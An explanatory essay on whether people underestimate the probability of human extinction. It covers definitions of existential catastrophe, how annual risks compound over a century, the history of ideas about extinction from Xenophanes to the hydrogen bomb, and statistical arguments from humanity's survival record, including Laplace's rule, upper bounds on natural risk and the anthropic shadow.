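# Why people may underestimate the chance that humanity ends: the assumption of permanence and existential-risk estimates

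## What the end of humanity means and what it would be to underestimate it

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers who study the end of humanity also worry about outcomes that would leave people alive but ruin their future, and about disasters that would kill hundreds of millions but still allow recovery. The possible causes are either natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, or anthropogenic (caused by people), such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a literature review, finds that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely and that the likelihood from human causes is far more uncertain.

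Many writers in the field hold that people take humanity's survival for granted and so judge its end less likely than they should. H. G. Wells made a similar complaint in 1894. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people may find it hard to take the danger as seriously as they ought because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster. The claim that people's estimates are too low is hard to assess, because writers give probabilities for different disasters and different periods, and nobody can look up the correct figure.

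### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction is easy to define but hard to cause, because a disaster would have to reach people in nearly every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that left the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago, might be enough, though ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars expect a few human populations to survive even that. Some surveys relax the definition and count a fall in world population below 5,000 people as extinction.

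An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Bostrom's original wording covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people born afterwards live very badly. This would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, excludes new dark ages because they would be terrible but not permanent. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period.

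The concept of human extinction is imprecise. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the extinction that matters is premature extinction. She adds that if humans slowly evolved into another species, or gave way to successors with the same capacity for intelligence and well-being, their disappearance need not be a catastrophe. This qualification matters little over a single century, except in scenarios where machines replace humanity.

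Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe has a particular set of values built into it. They argue that, under his definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it would have fallen so far short of its potential. They want researchers to study extinction separately from judgements about which futures are good. Two people could agree about everything that is likely to happen in the next hundred years and still give different figures for existential risk. They would have much less room to differ on the risk of extinction, which depends on whether any humans are still alive.

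A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but may allow recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. A large nuclear war could meet both. One team of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine caused by smoke blocking the sunlight, although a rival team expects much less smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks even a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

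The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how much estimates depend on whether the disaster in question is a catastrophe or extinction. Its organisers asked for the probability of each from experts on particular dangers and from superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The five-year limit makes the test for catastrophe strict. The Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades to do so, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential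 Risks"* (2023).

The experts' estimate for extinction was about a third of their estimate for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about a ninth of theirs. Comparing the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe with the experts' 6% for extinction would therefore make the superforecasters seem more worried, even though they gave lower estimates than the experts on both questions.

### From a year to a century

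A probability of extinction also means little until a period comes with it. Suppose that in any given year, if humanity has survived so far, the chance that it ends is *r*. The chance of getting through that year is then 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *r*), and through a hundred years (1 − *r*)^100. What remains is the chance that humanity ends at some point in the century:

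1 − (1 − *r*)^100

An annual risk that looks negligible can make humanity's survival over a long period unlikely. If the risk were 0.2% a year, or one in 500 (an invented figure), the chance of surviving a century would be 0.998^100, or about 82%, so the risk over the century would be about 18%. Multiplying 0.2% by 100 gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts the full risk of later years even in cases where humanity has already ended. Over a thousand years, the same annual risk would give a total risk of about 86%.

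Some published estimates give the risk per year and others per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 per year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century. Comparing the annual figure directly with a century figure, such as Ord's one in six, would make the gap between them look a hundred times wider than it is. The two figures also concern different causes and outcomes.

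The formula assumes that *r* stays the same from year to year, and few people in the field believe it does. Ord thinks humanity has entered a period of rising danger because its power has grown faster than its wisdom. If the risk changes, each year has its own *r*, and the chance of surviving the century is still the product of the yearly survival chances. A single decade at 2% a year, with no risk in the other ninety years, also gives a century total of about 18%, so readers can't tell from the total whether the danger is steady or concentrated in a few years.

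### What the probability of an unrepeatable event is

An insurer who says that a house has a one in 3,000 chance of burning down this year has counted houses and fires. On one view of probability, a probability is only the frequency of an event in some class of cases. This view has trouble with events that happen once or not at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls the problem of the single case. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. By that standard, the probability that humanity ends would have no meaning either.

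Most people who give a probability of extinction mean a degree of belief. The classic way to measure a degree of belief is through bets. If you consider 18 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if an event happens and nothing if it does not, your degree of belief in the event is 18%. But as Bostrom mentions, nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The usual solution is to ask what price you would consider fair, whether or not you would place the bet.

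Degrees of belief can differ from person to person, but each person's must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives extinction a probability of 6% and existential catastrophe only 4%, although every case of extinction would count as an existential catastrophe. She would pay six pence for a ticket that pays one pound if humanity goes extinct, and sell a one-pound ticket on existential catastrophe for four pence. She loses two pence if neither happens, and the same if humanity dies out, because the pound she wins covers the pound she owes. If a permanent tyranny takes over, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, she loses a further pound. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book, and many of them take it as a sign that the beliefs behind the bets are irrational.

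Greaves separates three meanings of *probability*. A credence is how confident a particular person is. An evidential probability is how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone thinks. An objective chance is a feature of the world, like the tendency of a fair coin to land heads half the time. An episode Bostrom describes shows how these can differ. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed this was impossible, so the objective chance had always been zero. Yet people who could not yet rule it out were right to give it some probability and to treat the test as a risk. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival to the end of this century would not by itself show that a figure of 18% had been too high.

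### Three forms of the assumption of permanence

The assumption of permanence means taking humanity's continued existence for granted. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. People can make this assumption in what they believe, in the probability they give to humanity ending, or in how they act.

Some people may believe that humanity cannot end, which means they give its end a probability of zero. The standard rule for learning from evidence multiplies a probability by a factor that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted what has happened. Zero times any factor is zero, so a person who really held this belief and followed the rule would never change her mind, whatever she learned about asteroids or weapons.

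A more modest mistake is to accept that humanity could end but give this too low a probability, such as one in a million when the evidence supports one in a hundred. Most writers seem to mean this by underestimation. Evidence can correct the mistake, but it is also the hardest form of underestimation to prove, because proving it requires establishing what probability the evidence supports.

People can give a reasonable probability of extinction and still act as if humanity will not end. Someone might tell a pollster that there is an 18% chance of extinction this century without letting it affect her vote or her plans for her grandchildren. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of degrees of belief in the 1920s, thought that probability measures belief as a basis for action. If he was right, one might infer that her true probability is much lower than 18%. That inference is shaky, because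 what people do depends on what they want as well as on what they expect. She may believe the 18% but think that nothing she does could change it, or she may care more about this year's rent. Bostrom adds an economic reason for inaction. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing towards it, so markets may supply too little of it.

### The missing benchmark

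People underestimate a risk when their estimate is lower than the correct one, or at least lower than a better one. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a thousand days and it rains on two hundred of them, she has underestimated the chance of rain. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction has not happened, and no one would be left to record it if it had.

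One could instead estimate humanity's risk from the extinctions of other species, but the result depends on which species one counts. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99% of all species that ever lived have died out. Humanity also belongs to narrower classes, such as mammals, the genus *Homo* and species with nuclear weapons. The last class has only one member, which has not gone extinct. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* illustrates the problem with a man's chance of living to eighty, which differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that humans are so unlike other species that researchers "must fumble in the dark" with whatever they have.

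Frequencies can still supply part of an answer. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, and Ord puts the chance that one more than a kilometre wide will strike in the coming century at about one in 120,000. The probability of extinction from such an impact is that figure multiplied by the chance that the impact would kill everybody, which is a matter of judgement. For engineered pandemics and advanced AI, the chance of the event itself is a matter of judgement too.

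People who have studied the chance of extinction disagree about it, so their opinions don't provide a single estimate to use in place of a count. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group materially changed the other's view. A member of the public who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% would be badly underestimating it according to the specialists' median, but not according to the superforecasters'. Events are also unlikely to show which group to trust in time to be useful. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's forecasts with what had happened, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and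 all 38 were short-term.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a way to score forecasters without waiting for the century to pass. They would randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The forecasters could learn their scores within days, and if the rules prevented collusion and lazy guessing, their best strategy would be to work out the answer that a careful person would reach. The method may well reduce carelessness and noise, but it cannot show whether the forecasts are accurate, because two teams that shared a blind spot would predict each other very well. Karger et al. concede that it measures intersubjective rather than objective truth.

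The remaining reading uses evidential probability. People underestimate the risk, in this sense, if their estimate is lower than the available evidence supports. Showing that they do requires going through the evidence on each danger and arguing about what it supports. Careful people will reach different estimates, often far apart, so a gap between the public's estimate and any one expert's proves little about whether the public underestimates the risk. Inconsistency is easier to establish. If someone gives extinction a one in ten chance under one wording of a question, and one in a million under another wording that means the same, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

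## Why human extinction was long thought impossible

The philosopher Émile Torres writes in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* that only two centuries ago, nearly everyone in the Western world would have said that humanity could not die out for good. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, the intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan (2020) also finds that the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old. Earlier writers described floods, fires and the end of the world, often in detail, but they expected humanity to return afterwards, live on in heaven and hell, or continue in some form on other planets. If traces of these beliefs survive, they might help explain why people would take humanity's future for granted today.

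### Worlds that end and begin again

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of fossils of sea creatures found on dry land in Malta and Paros. He concluded that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases, and that every wet phase destroys all human life. According to Torres, Xenophanes thought this had already happened infinitely many times, and that humanity had always reappeared. Empedocles and the Stoics held similar views. Torres calls a temporary disappearance extinction in the weak sense, and a permanent one extinction in the strong sense. Xenophanes would have given weak extinction a probability of 100% and strong extinction 0%.

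Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped away earlier versions of humanity. Aristotle believed that people had perfected and then lost each art and science infinitely often. He even doubted whether anyone could safely say that they lived after the Trojan War, since the war would happen again and the next one might be closer than the last. If everything has happened before, no danger is unprecedented, and humanity can survive any disaster because it has already survived the same disaster infinitely many times.

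### The principle of plenitude

Moynihan thinks a deeper idea lay behind the cycles, the principle of plenitude, which holds that whatever can happen will happen. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he describes several versions of it. In the mildest, every possible thing happens at some time. In a stronger version, possible things happen reliably and repeatedly. In the strongest, everything possible is happening now and always will be.

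The mildest version, that every possible thing happens at least once, does not rule out permanent human extinction. Humans have already existed, so they could vanish forever without breaking the rule. If permanent extinction is possible, this version implies that it will happen. Only a version in which possible things keep happening rules it out. Humans are possible, so they would then have to return after any gap, however long.

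In Moynihan's reconstruction, Aristotle reasoned that if a species could disappear and never return, this would already have happened, because anything possible happens sooner or later. Yet the world is full of species, so species must be imperishable. This argument works only if the past is endless. If life on Earth began at some point, there may not have been time for every possible loss to occur.

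The argument also depends on the premise that everything possible happens at some time. Most people now readily reject this, because they think a glass that nobody ever drops could still have broken. Moynihan argues that ancient thinkers had no good way to say so, because they took "possible" to mean "sometimes happens". The alternative is to call something possible if it involves no contradiction. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali was working on this approach around 1100, and Christian theologians took up the problem because Aristotle's view seemed to leave God no freedom to have made a different world. William of Ockham and others could then imagine a world without any human minds, although they believed that God would never create one.

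The new concept of possibility also mattered for probability. In 1564 the Italian mathematician Gerolamo Cardano treated the result of each throw of a die as one of several that could have occurred. Someone who thinks that only actual events are possible can't say this about a die that is rolled once and then lost at sea, because only one result ever occurs. They also can't give a probability to a disaster that has never happened and may never happen.

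Moynihan's best evidence that religion was not the only obstacle to the idea of human extinction is the Roman poet Lucretius. Lucretius explained the world in material terms, without a protecting God, and predicted that it would one day fall apart. Yet he did not imagine humanity gone for good. He wrote that nature makes nothing unique, so no kind of creature has a last member, and that other worlds must hold other peoples.

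It is harder to know how widely people held the principle. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that historians of logic mostly agree that it dominated Western thought until the late Middle Ages, and argue mainly about how people used it. But he also says that Plato never states it and that most people were committed to it only tacitly, which makes it hard to find evidence that they didn't hold it.

### Providence and the conservation of value

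Christianity replaced the cycles with a single history that had a beginning and an end, and so ruled out even a temporary absence of humans. Torres argues that human extinction would have seemed as self-contradictory to a medieval Christian as a circle with corners, for two reasons. Christians believed that each person is immortal, and if humanity is just the sum of all people, then humanity is immortal too. They also believed that God's plan required human beings, because without them nobody could receive the rewards and punishments that would finally put the world's injustices right.

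These doctrines promised that souls would survive, not that people would go on living on Earth. A Christian who expected the Last Judgement within her lifetime, as some believers still do, did not take the next century for granted, but she did assume that history would end well, or at least justly. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Moynihan says that an apocalypse reveals the moral purpose of the world and usually moves people to another one, whereas extinction would reveal nothing and the natural world would continue without people.

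A related belief was that the world's total goodness could not diminish. Augustine wrote that individual things could gain or lose goodness, but that everything God had made was good because its maker was supremely good. On this view, a loss looked final only from a limited human perspective. Moynihan first called this the "indestructibility of value", but changed the term to "invariable value" at Ord's suggestion, because the doctrine also implied that nobody could make the world much better. Around 1800, the theologian William Paley still defended mice and mosquitoes by arguing that they kept up the amount of sentient life where no people lived.

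This confidence persisted even after astronomers came to accept, during the 1600s, that stars and planets could perish. Many writers assumed that people lived throughout the universe. Bernard le Bovier de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686) described neighbouring planets with intelligent inhabitants, and Immanuel Kant later wrote that he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited. If humanlike beings lived everywhere, they would still exist elsewhere after the Earth was destroyed. In Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* (1733), God watches with an equal eye as a bubble bursts and as a world does.

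Moynihan calls this attitude "cosmic nonchalance". People who held it accepted that humanity could go extinct, in the sense that everyone on Earth might die. But they didn't think this would be an existential catastrophe, because they believed that whatever made humanity valuable would exist elsewhere or evolve again. So if a writer from this period was calm about the end of the world, that may be weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

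### Fossils, a cooling Earth and the hydrogen bomb

In the Middle Ages, scholars explained fossils as jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like living things. Once naturalists recognised them as the remains of real organisms, they had to explain why many matched no known animal. The English naturalist John Ray saw that this implied that some species had vanished, but suggested instead that the animals were still alive in some unexplored part of the world. This was plausible for shellfish, but less so for the huge animals whose bones people were finding in Siberia and America by the 1740s. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that these bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons, and by 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

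People could accept that other species had died out without believing that humans could. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) treat the belief that humans stood apart from nature as a separate obstacle to accepting human extinction. This belief lasted at least until Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Four years later, William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany came from an extinct species of the genus *Homo*. But evolution also gave people a new reason for confidence. Moynihan notes that many Victorians understood it as steady improvement, and worried more that humanity would degenerate than that it would disappear.

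In 1778 the naturalist Georges Buffon used experiments to calculate when the Earth would become permanently uninhabitable. In the 1850s physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the Sun will burn out and the universe will reach a lifeless equilibrium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had only a few million years left, according to *Man of the Year Million*, an essay on H. G. Wells. Torres says that scientists of the time expected the end in tens of millions of years, and that scientists today put it many trillions of years away. Under any of these estimates, a person could accept that extinction was certain and still feel sure that humanity would survive the next ten thousand years.

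In 1773, the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the likelihood of a comet hitting the Earth. Pierre-Simon Laplace remarked in 1796 that the chance was low but would accumulate over long periods, though he expected civilisation to re-emerge after an impact. In the 1830s, catastrophes fell out of favour as scientific explanations. For almost 150 years, Torres writes, the orthodox view was that natural disasters were always local. That view began to give way in 1980, when a team of scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and it collapsed about a decade later, when scientists identified the Chicxulub crater.

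This is the clearest case in the history of experts underestimating a danger. They wrongly gave almost no weight to worldwide natural disasters. But if ÓhÉigeartaigh is right about natural causes, the danger they overlooked was small over any one century.

In the 1950s, nuclear weapons led people to think that humanity could go extinct in their own time. Torres finds that hardly anyone had connected the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 with the end of the species. People expected the new bombs to wreck civilisation but leave survivors. They changed their minds after the invention of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and especially after Castle Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands in 1954. The explosion was two and a half times as large as its designers had expected, and monitors detected its radioactive particles in North America, Europe, India and Australia. This suggested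 that a war with such bombs might cover the planet with fallout. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists including Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race".

Governments could now cause human extinction within the lifetimes of people already alive. But if ÓhÉigeartaigh's doubts about extinction through nuclear war are justified, some people in the 1950s may have gone from underestimating the risk of extinction to overestimating it.

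### An Enlightenment discovery or a series of shocks

Moynihan and Torres agree on much of this history but interpret it differently. Moynihan's *X-Risk*, from which he adapted his timeline, presents the idea of human extinction as a product of Enlightenment science and philosophy. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) covers the subject from the earliest Greek philosophers to the present. The Salon article describes four ruptures in thinking about extinction. The decline of religion and the second law of thermodynamics brought about the first, in the mid-nineteenth century. The other three came in the past 80 years, with the hydrogen bomb, the discovery that asteroids can cause mass extinctions, and the recent belief that this century will be more dangerous than the last.

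Torres says that the idea of permanent human extinction entered Western thought only in the nineteenth century. But Moynihan points to the French philosopher Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, humanity would disappear with it irreversibly. If Moynihan has read d'Holbach correctly, Torres's date is too late for the idea's first appearance. Novels about the last man followed, by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville in 1805 and Mary Shelley in 1826. In Shelley's novel, a plague kills humanity while the rest of nature carries on.

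Torres reasonably replies that few people took such scenarios seriously until scientists identified a credible way for humanity to die out. Beard and Torres themselves include Shelley's novel among the earliest thinking about extinction from natural causes. Much of the dispute is over whether to date an idea from when someone first had it or from when many people believed it. The later date matters more for whether people underestimate the risk, because a conjecture in the 1770s that hardly anyone accepted would not have changed most people's confidence that humanity would last.

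Moynihan and Torres also disagree about what kept people from conceiving of human extinction. Moynihan mainly blames the idea of plenitude, and he cites Lucretius as someone who rejected providence but still didn't conceive of extinction. Torres puts more weight on Christianity. The timing gives Torres some support, because philosophers had the logical tools to describe a world without humans by about 1300, but another four centuries or more passed before many of them treated it as a real prospect. Both obstacles may have mattered, with the religious one persisting after the logical one had weakened.

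Moynihan regards the discovery that humanity could go extinct as perhaps one of its crowning achievements, while Torres calls it a series of traumas. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, attacks Moynihan for presenting this history as a triumph of reason without once mentioning eugenics. That is a serious objection to how he tells the history, but it doesn't affect his evidence about when people first thought extinction possible.

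### From old doctrines to present habits

Wells published "The Extinction of Man" in the *Pall Mall Gazette* on 25 September 1894, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wells, H G*. Cuvier had described extinct species about a century earlier, but Wells observes that people still find the bare idea of human extinction incredible, although the fossil record gives them no reason to expect an exception. He offers four ways it might happen: huge crabs that come ashore, man-eating octopuses, ants that spread out of Central Africa, and a plague that kills everyone instead of the usual ten to thirty per cent. He concludes that "Man's complacent assumption of the future is too confident."

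H. G. Wells writes that for every other dominant animal, the hour of its greatest power was the eve of its overthrow. But in the fossil record, that "eve" can last for millions of years, so the pattern is almost no evidence about the next hundred. His explanation of why people are complacent about extinction is more interesting. Without mentioning Aristotle or the Church, he blames human egotism and the fact that life had been easy for "a generation or so". If he was right about the second cause, complacency should fade after a hard generation and return after an easy one, whatever people believe about the cosmos.

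Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that the doctrine of plenitude is probably still intuitive, because people find it easier to think of the possible as what sometimes happens than as whatever involves no contradiction. Someone who thinks this way would struggle to take an unprecedented disaster seriously. The idea is plausible but still a guess, and Moynihan would like psychologists to test it.

Even if the guess is correct, people need not have inherited the habit. Aristotle may have built a theory on an intuition that most humans share, in which case the habit produced the doctrine, and the doctrine's disappearance changed little. An inherited habit should be stronger in societies that Greek philosophy and Christianity shaped, while one that comes from the way human minds work should appear everywhere, including in young children. Old books can't settle this, because the ones in these histories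 are overwhelmingly Western and the people who wrote them were a tiny and unusual minority. Moynihan himself compares the record of past ideas to the fossil record, in which most animals left no trace.

Old doctrines can also disappear without continuing to shape how people think. People once believed that the inside of the Earth was habitable because they were convinced that no part of creation would go to waste, and the astronomer Edmond Halley made remarks to this effect in the 1690s. Few people today find that view appealing. Torres thinks that confidence in humanity's survival has also disappeared, and that a widespread belief that disaster is close has replaced it. If so, and if people still underestimate the probability of extinction, the lingering influence of Greek or Christian cosmology is unlikely to be the reason.

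## What humanity's survival so far shows

People can expect humanity to last without sharing Aristotle's or Augustine's beliefs. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and has survived ice ages, plagues and the most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years. This record is the best argument for expecting humanity to survive another century. It is strong evidence about dangers that existed throughout that time, but weak evidence about those people have created since 1945.

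### Two thousand centuries without an extinction

Pierre-Simon Laplace, who considered the danger from comets in the 1790s, also worked out a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Under his rule of succession, if an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Humanity has lived through about 2,000 centuries and gone extinct in none of them, so its risk in the next one is:

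(0 + 1)/(2,000 + 2) = 1/2,002, or about 0.05%

Counting extinctions alone would give a risk of zero, which is too confident. Laplace avoids this by first treating every possible risk per century, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. Each safe century then makes the higher values less plausible. After one safe century the rule gives a risk of one in three, and after ten it gives one in twelve. With such a long record, the unit of time hardly matters. Counting 200,000 years instead of 2,000 centuries gives a total risk for the next hundred years of 100/200,101, still about 0.05%.

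Starting from ignorance probably makes this answer too high for natural risks. It implies that a new species has a 50% chance of dying out in its first century, but mammal species typically last hundreds of thousands of years or more, which justifies a much lower starting estimate. The answer may also be far too low, because the rule treats the coming century as one more trial like the previous 2,000.

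### An upper bound on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, don't choose a starting assumption. They ask how well each possible rate of extinction would have predicted the record. If the chance of extinction in any year is *p*, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is:

(1 − *p*)^200,000

The likelihood of an annual extinction risk *p* is the probability that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were *p*. At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the likelihood is about two in a billion, so either the true risk was lower or humanity has been extremely lucky. The likelihood is 10% at one in 87,000 a year and less than one in a million at one in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude with modest confidence that the annual natural risk is below one in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is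 below one in 14,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.11% and 0.7%.

A likelihood of 10% doesn't mean that the rate has a 10% chance of being correct, because that chance also depends on how plausible the rate was to begin with. The limits are upper bounds rather than best guesses, and Ord's own estimates for particular natural dangers are much lower. If anything, humanity should be safer from nature now than it was for most of its history, because there are far more people and they live almost everywhere.

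A longer survival record lowers the upper limit. If humanity is as old as a 315,000-year-old fossil from Morocco, the limit falls from one in 87,000 to one in 137,000. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago gives one in 870,000, the figure ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. This last figure is less trustworthy because several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived, so the survival of the genus is only indirect evidence about any one species in it. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect, 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, is also higher than one in 870,000.

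The more cautious limits fit the other evidence well. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes are the only possible exception. One recent estimate is that they erupt every 17,000 years, and if each eruption killed everyone, the risk would be well above one in 87,000 a year. But the biggest recent eruption, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, evidently did not kill everyone. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

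### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. If they had brought a 1% risk of extinction every year, the chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 would have been 0.99^81, or about 44%. Survival at those odds would not be very surprising, so it is only weak evidence that the risk was nearly zero rather than 1% a year.

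| Annual risk of extinction | Risk over a century | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | effectively zero | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | effectively zero | 92% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | less than one in a million | 99.4% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 99.9% |

The test of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, applied to those 81 years, gives an annual extinction risk of about 2.8%, the rate at which humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving that long. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out in the next hundred years. Laplace's rule, with 81 safe years instead of 200,000, gives a 55% chance. Both chances are high because 81 years is too short a record to rule out even enormous risks, so neither is a sensible estimate of the danger.

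Other evidence can give a better estimate of the risk from nuclear war, which depends on how likely a war is and how likely it is to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that even a large nuclear war would do so, but a small risk could still exceed the natural one. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. With Kennedy's lower figure, the risk of extinction that year was one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for the annual risk from natural causes. Kennedy's odds were a guess, the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. Even so, nuclear war would have to be much less likely, or much less likely to cause extinction, for its risk to be as low as that from asteroids.

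Some dangers are partly natural and partly human, such as a new disease that evolves without anyone's help and then spreads by air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if natural diseases now had a one in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the original risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. Humanity's past survival is therefore still useful evidence about diseases, because anyone who claims the risk is that high has to explain what has changed.

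There is no record for weapons that nobody has built yet. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks further breakthroughs will probably make possible weapons even more devastating than nuclear bombs. Humanity's survival through 2,000 centuries is reasonable evidence that this century will be safe from supervolcanoes, but very poor evidence that it will be safe from engineered pathogens. It is easy to make the mistake of applying the record to both, especially if people treat the worst disaster they remember as the worst that can happen.

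### Disasters that leave no one to record them

An observation selection effect distorts even the record of natural dangers. Only survivors can look back at the record, so no one will ever find that their own species died out.

The problem came up in a debate about particle accelerators. Some people feared that collisions in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Another fear was vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and the collapse would spread at the speed of light. A safety report argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often than the collider would. The Earth has survived those collisions for billions of years, which seems to prove them harmless.

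Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's survival so far gives a false sense of security. Suppose vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Only the few regions that escaped by luck would have inhabitants, who would all find that their planet had never suffered such a disaster. They might feel safe, but they would probably not last much longer.

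The solution is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed the observers. If another planet in the solar system had turned into a black hole or a strangelet, astronomers could still detect its mass, and they have found no such object. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because it would reach people at the same moment as any sign of it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would survive that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that vacuum decay is rare.

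"How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?", by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, concludes with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters capable of destroying the Earth strike less than once every billion years on average. Natural particle collisions are at least a thousand times as frequent as those in a particle accelerator, so the accelerator's risk of destroying the Earth is below one in a trillion a year.

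*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's age is evidence only about disasters that also ruin regions where no planet has formed yet. Hostile robots from another civilisation, which Tegmark and Bostrom list as a danger, would be more likely to attack planets that already exist. The objection is correct, but it matters less for the revised version of their paper, which uses the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom also say their result does not apply to nuclear war or engineered microbes, which are uncommon in nature.

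### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extend the worry to disasters that would probably, but not certainly, have killed everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have survived to observe, and argue that this missing history makes people underestimate dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Suppose 1,000 Earth-like planets each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given million years, and each population has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. Survivors who took one in eleven as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the eruptions get deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković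 and colleagues write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

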